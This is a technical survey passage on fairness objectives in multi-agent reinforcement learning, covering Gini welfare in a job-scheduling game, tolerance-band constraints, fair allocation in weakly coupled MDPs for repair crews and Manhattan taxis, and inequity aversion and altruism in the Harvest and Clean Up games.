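In Jiang and Lu's Job Scheduling game, four agents move on a grid of 25 squares, one of which is a server. An agent earns a point for every step it spends on the server. No two agents can share a square, and each agent sees only the squares next to it. If the agents took equal turns and lost no time changing places, each would use the server a quarter of the time.

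In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) reran FEN and SOTO on this game and got very different results from the earlier papers. The table gives the share of time the server was in use, the shares of the worst-off and best-off agents, and the coefficient of variation (CV). "All" and "neighbours" indicate who received the agents' advantages during training.

| Experiment | Method | In use | Worst-off | Best-off | CV |
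|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Lu | Each agent for itself | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.57 |
| Jiang and Lu | FEN | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | FEN, agents know the average | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Gini, one network, all | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Gini, SOTO, all | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Alpha-fairness, SOTO, all | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
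| Zimmer and colleagues | Gini, SOTO, neighbours | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Zimmer and colleagues | Alpha-fairness, SOTO, neighbours | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.61 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | FEN | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gini, SOTO | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.71 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | FEN with tolerance band | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Gini, SOTO with tolerance band | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.44 |

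In Nguyen and colleagues' runs, four agents trained on generalized Gini welfare kept the server busy 99% of the time, while one of them had it almost permanently. Their coefficient of variation was 1.71, close to the 1.73 that results when one of four agents has everything (taking the standard deviation over all four).

### Did the function fail, or the learning?

Nguyen and colleagues blame the objective, arguing that a single welfare number mixes equity with efficiency and so cannot guarantee that similar agents end up with similar outcomes. That complaint was fair for the machine with two agents, where Gini welfare gave A the whole hour, but it does not fit this game. With weights of $1/2^i$, a monopoly of the server scores at most 1/16 (0.0625), while the shares that Zimmer and colleagues measured score about 0.20. An even split would beat the monopoly even if the server stood idle 70%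 of the time. The function ranks these outcomes as a fair-minded observer would, but the agents did not find the better one.

Zimmer and colleagues' own results also suggest this. With the same function, game and network, the worst-off agent got 0.20 when advantages went to all the agents and 0.02 when they went only to neighbours. Neighbours on the grid are agents within one square, so the occupant did not receive the advantages of agents waiting further away. Methods with a central critic had the lowest CVs in this game. Jiang and Lu also found that results for a given objective depended heavily on the learner. When they trained agents to maximise minimum welfare, the server was in use 47% of the time with separate policies, 12% with one central policy, and 62% when each agent had FEN's controller and sub-policies.

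Learners can get stuck when one agent occupies the server and the other three have learned to stay away. No agent can then improve the outcome alone, because the server stands idle if the occupant leaves, and the others cannot enter while it stays. Two agents would have to change their policies together. The monopoly is therefore an equilibrium in the sense of *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, so a proof that welfare never falls and that policies settle at an equilibrium does not rule it out.

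In *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) describe the same obstacle when a central allocator scores each agent's possible actions. If the score reflects only the change in that agent's own total, an agent never scores better by giving something up. Suppose four agents have totals of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Generalized Gini welfare rises by 1/16 if the richest takes another unit and doesn't change if it declines, although welfare would rise by 1/2 if the unit went to the poorest. Kumar and Yeoh add a correction that discourages a well-off agent from taking what others could use, and report that it matters most where the benefit depends on several agents acting together.

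SOTO's selfish start may make things worse. In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) trained six agents on a game in which each one claims or yields a unit of some resource at every step. A sole claimer gets the unit, several claimers destroy a fraction $c$ of it and split the rest, and if nobody claims, the unit goes to the poorest agent. Agents with one network and generalized Gini welfare learned to yield and wasted nothing. SOTO agents all claimed at every step, which was equal but left only 10% of the resource when $c$ was 0.9. Yielding is unusually easy to learn in this game because the poorest agent gets the unit when everyone yields, and SOTO also wasted nothing in another game with three servers. Still, agents that first learn to claim may not unlearn it. The yielding team is vulnerable too, because one agent that always claims would take everything.

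As written, Zimmer and colleagues' objective is the welfare of expected returns, and the server's position changes at random between episodes. If whichever agent starts nearest takes the server and keeps it, each of the four can expect to hold it about a quarter of the time over many episodes. At 99% use, those expected returns have a generalized Gini welfare of 0.23, compared with 0.21 for perfectly even turns at 91% use. The objective therefore scores a randomly assigned monopoly higher than even turns, just as it allowed a courier to toss one coin for the whole run. The algorithm, however, resets its estimates of the agents' returns to zero at the start of every episode, which a reader probably wouldn't know from the formula alone. It therefore ranks the current occupant as the richest and should push against the monopoly.

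### A tolerance band around the mean

Nguyen and colleagues replace the welfare function with a constraint. Let $x_i$ be what agent $i$ obtains in an episode and $\bar x$ the mean. The designer chooses a tolerance $\tau$ and treats every outcome between $(1-\tau)\bar x$ and $(1+\tau)\bar x$ as equal enough. An agent outside the band has an excess, and the measure of inequity compares each agent's excess with the average excess $\bar e$:

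$$e_i=\max(|x_i-\bar x|-\tau\bar x,\,0),\qquad H=\tfrac12\sum_i|e_i-\bar e|.$$

$H$ is called the minimum reallocation of excess. With outcomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and a tolerance of 20%, the band runs from 20 to 30. The poorest and richest agents each have an excess of 10, and $H$ is 10. Moving 10 units from the richest agent to the poorest brings everyone inside the band, so $H$ measures how much must be moved, in the same units as the outcomes.

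The agents then maximise their total return on condition that the expected value of $H$, averaged per agent, stays below a budget $\varepsilon$. A multiplier $\lambda$ acts as the price of breaking the condition. Training goes as follows:

1. Run some episodes with the current policies and calculate every agent's excess and $H$.
2. Every few episodes, raise $\lambda$ if $H$ is over budget and lower it if $H$ is under, but never below zero.
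3. Subtract from each agent's advantage a penalty proportional to $\lambda$ and to its own excess.
4. Update the policies as usual.

When the agents stay within budget for long enough, $\lambda$ falls to zero and they maximise only the total return. Nguyen and colleagues added this procedure, which is compatible with almost any existing algorithm, to FEN, SOTO and two standard methods. They report that in the pac-man game and Job Scheduling it lowered $H$ by about 20% to 60%, while total returns stayed level or rose slightly.

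In Job Scheduling, the constraint did little for the worst-off agent, which went from 0.03 to 0.05 with FEN and stayed at 0.00 with SOTO. No version came near the 0.18 and 0.20 of the earlier papers, so the agents did not learn to take turns under the constraint either. This is further evidence that the welfare function was not to blame. A stronger penalty would probably not have helped, since raising the ceiling on $\lambda$ beyond 12 to 15 made little difference in a separate test with SOTO.

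The measure is also flawed because it is zero whenever all the agents have the same excess, and the excess counts shortfalls and surpluses alike. If two agents get 50 each and the other two get nothing, the mean is 25, everyone's excess is 20, and $H$ is zero. Two agents could therefore share the server permanently and shut out the other two without breaking the constraint. If one of the rich agents then gives 25 to one of the poor ones, the outcomes become 0, 25, 25 and 50, and $H$ rises from 0 to 20. The paper states that such a transfer can never raise $H$, but this one does, which violates even the weak form of equity. Using the total excess would avoid the problem, because it falls from 80 to 40 after the same transfer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest measuring the excess above and below the mean separately, but only to make the results easier to interpret.

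Other work also uses constraints, including *AdaFair-MARL* (2025), which adapts its fairness constraints during training. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* describes such methods as easy to interpret but often tied to one domain. A tolerance of 20% is easier to explain to the users of a server than an $\alpha$ of 0.9. But within the tolerance, outcomes are ranked only by their total, and the designer has to choose the tolerance and the budget without knowing in advance what the agents can learn to achieve.

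## Many claimants on one limited budget

An electricity company has hundreds of machines spread over a region and only a few crews to replace them. Each machine ages at its own pace and costs more to run as it gets older. Replacing one machine doesn't change the condition of the others, but it occupies a crew that could have gone elsewhere. If the crews keep going to the same districts, customers in the other districts have frequent failures.

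Researchers call this kind of problem a weakly coupled Markov decision process. Each claimant, here a machine, has its own states, actions and rewards, and the claimants are linked only by a limit on how much of some resource they can use in total at each step. The simplest version, called a restless bandit, has one resource and two actions, serving a claimant or leaving it alone. It is "restless" because a claimant's state can change even when the learner leaves it alone.

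In *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024) look for the policy that maximizes the generalized Gini welfare of machines' expected returns. Each machine passes through three ages and stays in the worst one until a crew replaces it. It earns between 0 and 1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.95 its return is at most 20.

### The exact solution and its size

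When the probabilities are known, occupancy measures turn the problem into a linear programme, as they did for a single learner with several parties. The welfare function is the smallest weighted sum over all $n!$ ways of assigning the weights to the claimants, but the programme doesn't have to list them. It introduces a number $x_i$ for each weight and $y_j$ for each claimant, and solves

$$\max \sum_i x_i+\sum_j y_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i+y_j\le w_i\,u_j\ \text{ for all } i,j,$$

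where $u_j$ is claimant $j$'s return, a linear function of the occupancy measure. Adding up the inequalities along any assignment shows that the objective can never exceed that assignment's weighted sum. By linear programming duality, its maximum equals the smallest of these sums. Seven claimants therefore need 49 inequalities instead of 5,040 orderings.

The programme grows exponentially with the number of machines, because it needs a variable for every action in each joint state, and $n$ machines with three possible ages each have $3^n$ joint states. If the company can replace one machine per step, two machines need 31 variables and seven need 17,510. Tu and colleagues measured total times of 0.03 seconds for two machines and 14 minutes for seven, with most of the 14 minutes spent constructing the programme. Twenty machines would have about 3.5 billion joint states. Maximising the utilitarian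 sum would have the same problem, since the joint states don't depend on the welfare function.

### Why equity is free among identical claimants

Tu and colleagues prove that if the claimants are identical, the designer can ignore the Gini weights and maximise the utilitarian sum over policies that treat the claimants interchangeably, basing choices on their states and not their names.

An example with two machines and one repair crew illustrates the argument. Suppose a working machine earns 1 per step and then breaks down with probability one half. A broken machine earns nothing until the crew repairs it, which takes one step. When both are broken, the crew always repairs machine 1 first. In the long run, machine 1 works for 22 of every 33 steps and machine 2 for 20.

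1. Swap the names, so that the crew favours machine 2. Because the machines are identical, the returns are now (20, 22).
2. Average the occupancy measures of the two policies. The result is a valid occupancy measure, so some policy produces it. Here, that policy tosses a coin when both machines are broken, and each machine works for 21 steps. With $n$ machines, the average runs over all $n!$ ways of renaming them.
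3. No policy's generalized Gini welfare can exceed its average return, because the weights add up to 1 and the larger ones fall on the poorer claimants. With Gini welfare's weights, (22, 20) scores 20.5, and its average is 21.
4. Now take the policy with the highest average return and even it out as in steps 1 and 2. Every claimant then gets exactly that average, so the policy's welfare equals the highest average, which by step 3 is the most that any policy can reach.

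The example uses long-run averages and the theorem uses discounted returns, but the reasoning is the same. The theorem holds for every choice of weights, and Tu and colleagues extend it to other concave, impartial functions, including a form of alpha-fairness.

Under full symmetry, equalizing expected returns therefore does not reduce the total. Maximizing Nash welfare reduced the total by 40% when A earned 10 per hour and B earned 2, but it would not reduce it here. The symmetry has to cover the claimants' dynamics and rewards, how much of the resource each uses, and the starting conditions. If the company knows that machine 2 starts out broken, swapping the machines' names no longer gives an equivalent problem.

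The equality also holds only in expectation, as with the courier who tosses a coin once. A crew that always served the machine in better condition and abandoned the other would be choosing without regard to the machines' names. If this policy maximised the total, it would also be optimal for equity under the theorem, even though one machine would stand idle in every run.

### Counting machines instead of naming them

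If it doesn't matter which machine is which, the learner needs to know only how many machines are in each state. Seven machines that can each be one of three ages have 2,187 joint states but only 36 possible sets of counts. The linear programme for the counts took 0.16 seconds to solve, although preparing its data took more than three minutes.

For larger problems, Tu and colleagues train a neural network on the share of machines in each state and the share that the company can replace. The network scores each combination of state and action, and the algorithm draws actions according to these scores until the budget runs out. The network's size doesn't depend on the number of machines, so the same network can work for fleets of different sizes. A network trained on ten machines did about as well on fleets of 20 to 100 as networks trained for those sizes.

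The table shows generalized Gini welfare for five machines and one replacement per step, with weights that halve at each rank. In the first setting, running a worn-out machine costs more than replacing it. In the second, replacement always costs more.

| Method | Costly to run when worn | Costly to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 13.77 | 15.91 |
| Count network, trained on 2 to 5 machines | 13.28 | 15.86 |
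| Count network, trained on 5 machines | 12.96 | 15.87 |
| Network with a separate output for each machine | 12.83 | 14.73 |
| Whittle index | 12.47 | 15.86 |
| Highest immediate reward | 12.08 | 6.70 |
| Fixed rotation | 11.87 | 14.64 |
| Most worn first | 10.01 | 9.25 |
| Random | 8.95 | 11.98 |

The Whittle index, which Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, gives each machine a priority that depends only on its own state. Whittle designed it for the utilitarian sum, but the theorem explains why it can also do well on an equity objective. The fixed rotation replaces each machine once every five steps, so every machine gets the same share of the resource. However, the crew often replaces machines that don't need it and leaves others that do need it waiting.

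### When a platform shares the system

Taxi drivers compete for passengers much as machines compete for crews, but a taxi platform also sets prices, which change how many passengers there are. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* adds a large actor of this kind, the major player, to the small claimants, the minor players. The objective is

$$J_0+\kappa\,\phi(J_1,\dots,J_n),$$

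where $J_0$ is the platform's return, $J_1,\dots,J_n$ are the drivers' returns and $\kappa$ is the weight on the drivers' welfare.

The platform and the drivers are not interchangeable, so the problem is no longer fully symmetric. The drivers are still interchangeable with one another if they are identical and the platform is affected only by how many drivers do what, not by which ones. Equalizing the drivers' returns then leaves the platform's return unchanged. The designer can replace $\phi$ with the drivers' average return and again search only among policies that treat drivers interchangeably. Equity among the drivers still requires no loss of efficiency, but a gain for the platform may lower the drivers' returns. The weight $\kappa$ determines that tradeoff, and the choice of $\phi$ does not affect it.

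The proof works for any welfare function with four properties:

- It never falls when some claimants gain and none lose.
- It is concave, so the average of two outcomes scores at least the average of their scores.
- It is impartial.
- It equals $c$ when every claimant has $c$.

The first two are weak enough to admit both the average and minimum welfare. The last property ensures that welfare comes in the same units as the platform's return, which matters once the two are added together. If two drivers go from (4, 4) to (8, 8), the product of their returns rises by 48, which could swamp the platform's return. Nash welfare therefore has to enter as the geometric mean, which rises by 4. Alpha-fairness becomes

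$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i u_i^{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

which ranks outcomes as before but returns 4 for (4, 4). The Gini index lacks every property except impartiality, so it enters as Gini welfare, which has all four.

Some common ideas of fairness are not both concave and impartial. The number of drivers who earn at least some minimum income is not a concave function of their incomes, because it jumps at the threshold. Giving certain customers or drivers a larger weight by name violates impartiality.

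### Taxis in Manhattan

The paper tests the method in a simulator of 15 Manhattan taxi zones, calibrated on New York's yellow taxi records from July to November 2025. Every three minutes, the platform sets a price multiplier for each pair of zones and decides which idle taxis take passengers or drive empty to another zone. The table shows the platform's return plus the drivers' generalized Gini welfare for three of the five fleet sizes.

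| Taxis | Count network | Best income now | Poorest driver first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 421 | 354 | 260 | 66 |
| 180 | 597 | 475 | 308 | −4 |
| 300 | 602 | 503 | 318 | −74 |

"Best income now" learns prices but assigns taxis by solving a linear programme for the current step alone. The count network beat it by 19% to 26% across the fleet sizes. With 300 taxis, the count network kept 64% of the fleet occupied and had an average price multiplier of 1.38, compared with 28% and 2.95 for "Best income now".

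Serving the poorest driver first did much worse, but the comparison is weak evidence about that rule. The tested version used a fixed multiplier of 5.10 and never moved idle taxis to busier zones, so it had few passengers to share out.

The negative scores in the random column mean that some drivers spent more on driving than they earned, since the platform's fees can't be negative. The geometric mean is undefined for negative values, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover Nash welfare in this simulator.

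A network that works with counts decides how many taxis take each action, and a separate rule picks which ones. A smaller test with four Midtown zones compared choosing randomly among equivalent taxis with always taking the lowest-numbered ones. The average return was similar, but generalized Gini welfare was clearly lower under the numbered rule. With the random choice, welfare stayed close to the average return (70.6 against 72.2 for ten taxis).

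### When the claimants differ

Suppose machine 1 in the two-machine example now earns 2 per working step. Over 33 steps, favouring machine 1 gives (44, 20). Favouring machine 2 gives (40, 22), whereas the first step of the proof requires (20, 44). The first policy has the higher utilitarian sum, 64 against 62, but the second has the higher Gini welfare, 26.5 against 26. Greater equity now means a lower total, so maximising the total no longer finds the best policy for Gini welfare.

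*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* leaves this case open and suggests sorting claimants into a few types. Swapping would still work within a type, so claimants of the same type would have equal expected returns. The designer would then only have to weigh the types against one another.

### Correcting each claim as it arrives

Kumar and Yeoh give up on finding the best policy and adjust allocations as they happen. Their framework, GIFF, needs no symmetry and no new training. It starts from agents that have already learned $Q(a)$, the long-term return they can expect from each action $a$. At every step, a central allocator collects these values and chooses one action per agent so as to maximise their total within the budget. GIFF changes the values before the allocator sees them:

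$$Q'(a)=(1-\beta)\,Q(a)+\beta\,\big[\Delta F(a)+\delta\,(\Delta F(a)-\overline{\Delta F}(a))\,\Delta Q(a)\big].$$

Here $\Delta F(a)$ is the change in a chosen fairness function $F$ if the agent's total so far rises by $Q(a)$ and nobody else's changes. The term $\overline{\Delta F}(a)$ is the average change if one of the other agents took the action instead, and $\Delta Q(a)$ is how much better the action is than the agent's worst option. Raising the weight $\beta$ shifts the allocator from efficiency towards fairness, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the correction.

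In the earlier example of four agents with totals of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the richest never scored better by giving something up. Now suppose the richest agent holds a job that pays 1 per step, and another agent can take the job only after it leaves. Under generalized Gini welfare, with weights that halve at each rank and add up to 1, staying raises welfare by 0.067. If one of the others had the job, welfare would rise by 0.31 on average. The correction subtracts $\delta$ times the difference, or $0.24\,\delta$, from the score for staying. Leaving scores zero, so with $\beta=1$ it becomes the better choice once $\delta$ passes about 0.27.

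Kumar and Yeoh tested such a job with four agents over 100 steps. If one agent never leaves, it earns 100. Constant turn-taking earns 50 in total because each handover takes a step. The best even division earns 96, or 24 each. By trying different values of $\beta$ and $\delta$, they found settings that came close to this even division, with $\delta$ around 0.1 for alpha-fairness. Under generalized Gini welfare, the correction began to matter at around 0.3, and high values of both weights led to constant turn-taking.

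They also simulated 1,000 shared taxis in Manhattan during the morning rush, and measured unfairness by the variance of service rates across neighbourhoods and of trips across drivers. GIFF achieved a better trade-off between fairness and the share of requests served than Simple Incentives, a 2023 method made for ride-sharing. At high fairness weights, a variant of Simple Incentives without negative incentives left drivers more unequal than no adjustment did.

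The allocator adds up the agents' separate fairness gains, although their actions take effect together. Kumar and Yeoh prove that this sum never overstates the true combined gain for alpha-fairness, generalized Gini welfare, minimum welfare and negative variance, if the predicted returns are exact and no agent loses. They also prove that raising $\beta$ never lowers the sum within a single round, but this doesn't guarantee a fairer result over the whole run.

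The first guarantee doesn't extend to the Gini index. Suppose two agents have 0 and 10, and each gets 10 more. The poorer agent's gain alone would cut the index from 0.5 to 0, and the richer agent's gain alone would leave it at 0.5, so the predicted improvement, the sum of the two changes, is 0.5. When both agents gain, they have 10 and 20, the index is 0.17, and the true improvement is 0.33.

GIFF did well with the Gini index on records of 13,940 households that had sought help with homelessness. The allocator assigned each household to one of four services, such as emergency shelter or help with staying housed, using predictions of how likely the household was to become homeless again. The index measured how unequal these probabilities were between groups, and Kumar and Yeoh repeated the experiment for 38 ways of grouping households, such as by race or family size. GIFF cut the index by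 60% on 90% of the groupings. The baseline, their own adaptation of Simple Incentives, reduced it less reliably. It was at some disadvantage because it works by reducing variance, while the results were scored by the Gini index.

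## Harvest and Clean Up: self-interested agents sharing a renewable resource

In a fishery, this year's catch affects how many fish there will be next year, whereas the electricity company had the same number of crews at every step, however well it used them. A fishery may also have no central allocator, so each boat takes what it can. Researchers study this situation with two computer games, Harvest and Clean Up, in which several agents collect apples that grow back.

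### Why selfish learners ruin the resource

In Harvest, apples regrow faster when there are more uneaten apples nearby. If the agents eat every apple in a patch, nothing grows there for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. For example, if leaving one apple lets three more grow, and five agents are equally likely to eat each of them, an agent that leaves the apple can expect 0.6 apples, while an agent that eats it gets 1. An agent with the patch to itself would get all three by waiting.

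Clean Up requires work instead of restraint. Apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in the river that feeds it. The more waste there is, the more slowly the apples grow, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode begins just above that level, so no agent can eat until one cleans the river. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples grow in the field, where the other agents can eat them.

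Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained selfish agents on Harvest. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups of agents were clumsy for about the first 900 episodes, and the apples lasted. Then they became good at collecting and emptied the map halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

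After about 1,500 episodes, the harvest recovered because the agents learned to use a beam that removes whoever it hits from the game for 25 steps. With fewer agents collecting at once, the apples could regrow, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level. The agents had not learned restraint, and when Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, harvesting was much less sustainable.

### One minus the Gini index as a yardstick

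A single agent's return does not show whether the group is doing well, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

- efficiency, the total reward of all the agents per step;
- equality, which is 1 minus the Gini index of the agents' returns;
- sustainability, the average time step at which agents collect apples;
- peace, the average number of agents that are not in a time-out.

These measures described the results of selfish learning, and no agent trained on them. They often moved in different directions. During the recovery, efficiency and sustainability rose while peace fell. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. It guarded a territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more than the others. Equality was lower on maps with areas that agents could defend.

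An equality score also doesn't measure the size of the harvest. In the 2026 experiments of *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, seven selfish agents collected 211 apples in Harvest, while the most productive group collected 744. The selfish agents shared their apples almost equally, with 28 for the poorest and an average of 30, so an equality score would rate the outcome as close to ideal. Multiplying efficiency by equality, as Gini welfare in effect does, avoids this problem. Perolat and colleagues kept their four measures separate, but a tax planner discussed later uses a product of this kind.

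### Building inequity aversion into the reward

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, made inequality part of what each agent learns from. They adapted a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had developed for laboratory games. With $n$ agents and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, agent $i$ receives

$$U_i=r_i-\frac{a}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{b}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

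The weight $a$ sets the penalty for having less reward than others, and $b$ sets the penalty for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt. Because agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment, the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Every agent can see everyone's total.

The experiments used groups of five agents. In Clean Up, aversion to being ahead raised the harvest if enough agents had it, while aversion to being behind did not help. An agent averse to being ahead is penalised as soon as it gains a lead by eating while others clean, so it doesn't have to work out that the river will fill up much later. In Harvest, aversion to being ahead helped only slightly, while aversion to being behind helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. Agents in this version can use a beam to fine each other, and an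 agent that dislikes being behind has a reason to fine those who take the most.

Adding up $U_i$ over all the agents shows how this model relates to Gini welfare. Each gap between two agents counts once with weight $a$, for the poorer, and once with weight $b$, for the richer. The sum of all the gaps is $n^2\bar u\,G$, so

$$\sum_i U_i=n\bar u\Big(1-\frac{n}{n-1}(a+b)\,G\Big).$$

For five agents, the sum of utilities equals the total reward times one minus the Gini index when $a+b=0.8$. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with $a=5$ and $b=0.05$. With $a=5$ and $b=0$, the sum is negative when the Gini index exceeds 0.16.

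But each agent maximises its own $U_i$ rather than this sum, and it can raise $U_i$ by making others poorer. With five agents and $a=5$, a poorer agent gains 1.25 from destroying one apple of a richer agent, more than it would gain from collecting the apple if it did not compare itself with others. Fines can therefore protect the resource or lead agents to keep fining one another. In the October 2026 experiments on Harvest, seven agents with this kind of preference, and a fine of 50 for each hit, ended with a combined return of about −1,900.

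### How much altruism makes cooperation stable

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) replaces the comparison of rewards with proportional fairness. Each agent maximises the logarithm of its own return plus an altruism weight $\lambda$ times the sum of the logarithms of the others' returns. The agent is selfish when $\lambda=0$. When $\lambda=1$, all agents share the same objective, and the outcome that maximises it also maximises Nash welfare.

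They first work out how much altruism is needed in a one-round game in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $R$. If both defect, each gets $P$. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. In a prisoner's dilemma, $T>R>P>S$, so a selfish player always defects, although both would get more if both cooperated.

Suppose that both players are cooperating, and one considers defecting. If it continues to cooperate, its objective is $(1+\lambda)\log R$. If it defects, the objective is $\log T+\lambda\log S$. Cooperating is at least as good when

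$$(1+\lambda)\log R\ \ge\ \log T+\lambda\log S,\qquad\text{that is}\qquad \lambda\ \ge\ \frac{\log(T/R)}{\log(R/S)}.$$

With $T=5$, $R=3$ and $S=1$, defecting multiplies the defector's payoff by 5/3 and divides the other player's by 3. The other player's loss outweighs the defector's gain once the weight on it exceeds the threshold of 0.51/1.10, or about 0.46.

An agent that added $\lambda$ times the other's raw payoff to its own would need a weight of $(T-R)/(R-S)$, which is 1 here. The total is 6 whether one player defects or neither does, so even a fully altruistic agent would only be indifferent. The product falls from 9 to 5. (Xu and colleagues' definition of a dilemma requires $2R>T+S$, so these payoffs are just on its boundary.)

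As $S$ approaches zero, $\log(R/S)$ grows without limit and the threshold falls to zero. Even a very slightly altruistic agent would then refuse to defect against a cooperator, because defecting would leave the other player with almost nothing, which the logarithm penalises heavily.

The same penalty also makes it harder to escape from mutual defection, which Xu and colleagues don't discuss. A player who starts to cooperate alone gets $S$ while the other gets $T$, so its objective is $\log S+\lambda\log T$, compared with $(1+\lambda)\log P$ if it keeps defecting. Cooperating alone raises its objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\log(P/S)/\log(T/P)$. The table shows both thresholds for $T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=2$.

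| $S$ | Altruism that keeps mutual cooperation stable | Altruism that breaks up mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | more than 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | more than 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | more than 1 |

When $S$ is below 0.8, mutual defection is stable even under full altruism. The two players are then stuck in the same way as the four agents with one server. A low threshold means that cooperation will last if the players reach it, but does not guarantee that they will.

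The threshold also changes when a constant is added to every payoff. Adding 10 gives $T=15$, $R=13$ and $S=11$, and raises the threshold from 0.46 to 0.86. Xu and colleagues' general definition subtracts the lowest payoff in the game from every payoff before taking logarithms. In a prisoner's dilemma the lowest payoff is $S$, so this would turn $S$ into zero, where the logarithm is undefined. Their derivation leaves out the subtraction and assumes that all payoffs are positive.

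### Proportional fairness in Clean Up

For games with many steps, Xu and colleagues replace the payoffs with expected returns and train with the weights described earlier, which are one over the return. They ran Clean Up with seven agents, each with its own network and an 11-by-11-square view. Episodes lasted only 100 steps, so agents that started near the apples had an advantage. They measured efficiency by the number of apples the group ate and inequality by the Gini index.

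At full altruism, agents trained on proportional fairness ate about 120 apples per episode by the end of training and shared them fairly evenly. Agents trained on the utilitarian sum ate about 40, with a Gini index near 0.8. Only two of the seven had learned to harvest, while the rest cleaned or did nothing. If those two ate all the apples, an index of 0.8 means that one of them ate about four fifths.

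The utilitarian agents therefore got a third of the total that the others reached, although the total was their objective. The utilitarian sum is higher for 120 apples than for 40, so the failure was in the learning, not the objective. Xu and colleagues explain that each utilitarian agent learned from the rewards of all seven, most of which had nothing to do with its own actions. An agent that did nothing still received credit whenever another ate an apple. They argue that dividing by returns reduces this noise and pushes agents to explore when returns are unequal. When returns are equal, though, the division gives everyone the same weight, and the learning signal has the same form as under the utilitarian sum.

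Full altruism was also the worst setting for proportional fairness. Of the weights tested, 0.7 gave the most apples. At 0.2 the agents were too selfish to organise the cleaning, and at 1 they ate the fewest apples and had the highest Gini index. The differences in equality were small, since all the runs had an index between 0.05 and 0.2. With a second, less stable learning algorithm, 0.5 did best. The one-round theory doesn't predict this pattern, because in that theory more altruism never makes cooperation less stable. A plausible reason for the pattern is that an agent with some concern for itself gets a clearer signal about what its own actions achieve.

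Xu and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. They have no proof that the agents converge to an equilibrium, and their better algorithm uses the new objective in a standard update rule without the proof of improvement that usually justifies the rule. They tested only one game, in which apples regrew so fast that seven agents put little pressure on the supply. They also say that the utilitarian agents should have used a stronger learning algorithm.

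*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*, a June 2026 paper by the same four researchers, made that comparison. It tested alpha-fairness at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 against the utilitarian sum, with agents updating one at a time in both cases. In Clean Up, the fair agents ate barely more apples than the utilitarian ones, and the method from February seemed to do better than both. In Harvest, the fair agents ate slightly more than the utilitarian ones. The threefold gap in February was therefore probably due mostly to a weak utilitarian learner.

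Gini indices were lower under the fair objectives in both games, and generally fell as $\alpha$ rose. Above $\alpha=1$, however, training became unstable because the weights favour poorer agents so strongly that nearly the whole group learns from the agent that is learning worst. If that agent is stuck, the others get an erratic signal. Smaller updates only partly solved this. The method also requires positive rewards, so it can't be used in versions of Harvest where agents fine one another.

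### Selecting agents by Nash welfare

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026) uses Nash welfare to choose among trained agents, not as a training objective. Its agents can see what others do but not what rewards they get, so each agent learns to predict its own reward and uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. These estimates feed into a social preference, which may be benevolence (a gain when others do well), a fixed ratio between one's own outcome and the others', or the inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. The study compares these agents with agents that can see the true rewards.

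Every preference has weights to set, and the researchers tried many settings on three training runs each. They then chose the best setting twice, by total return and by Nash welfare, and trained each choice again on eight new runs. For returns $\bar R_i$, averaged over many episodes, their version of Nash welfare in Clean Up and Harvest is

$$\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\log\big(1+\max(\bar R_i,0)\big)\Big)-1.$$

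Adding 1 inside the logarithm prevents an agent with nothing from reducing welfare to zero. Welfare is about 116 when four agents have 382 apples each and a fifth has none, compared with 306 when the same total is split evenly. The maximum sets every negative return to zero, so an agent that loses 700 in fines counts the same as one that eats nothing.

The table shows results for five agents in Clean Up. The last column gives the two poorest agents' share of the cleaning, which would be 40% if all five cleaned equally.

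| Preference | Sees others' rewards | Apples | Nash welfare | Poorest agent | Cleaning by two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 248 | 37 | 5 | not reported |
| Benevolence | yes | 1,530 | 70 | 0 | 96% |
| Fixed ratio | yes | 1,405 | 65 | 5 | 86% |
| Inequity aversion | yes | 964 | 178 | 96 | not reported |
| Benevolence | no | 1,286 | 214 | 83 | 89% |
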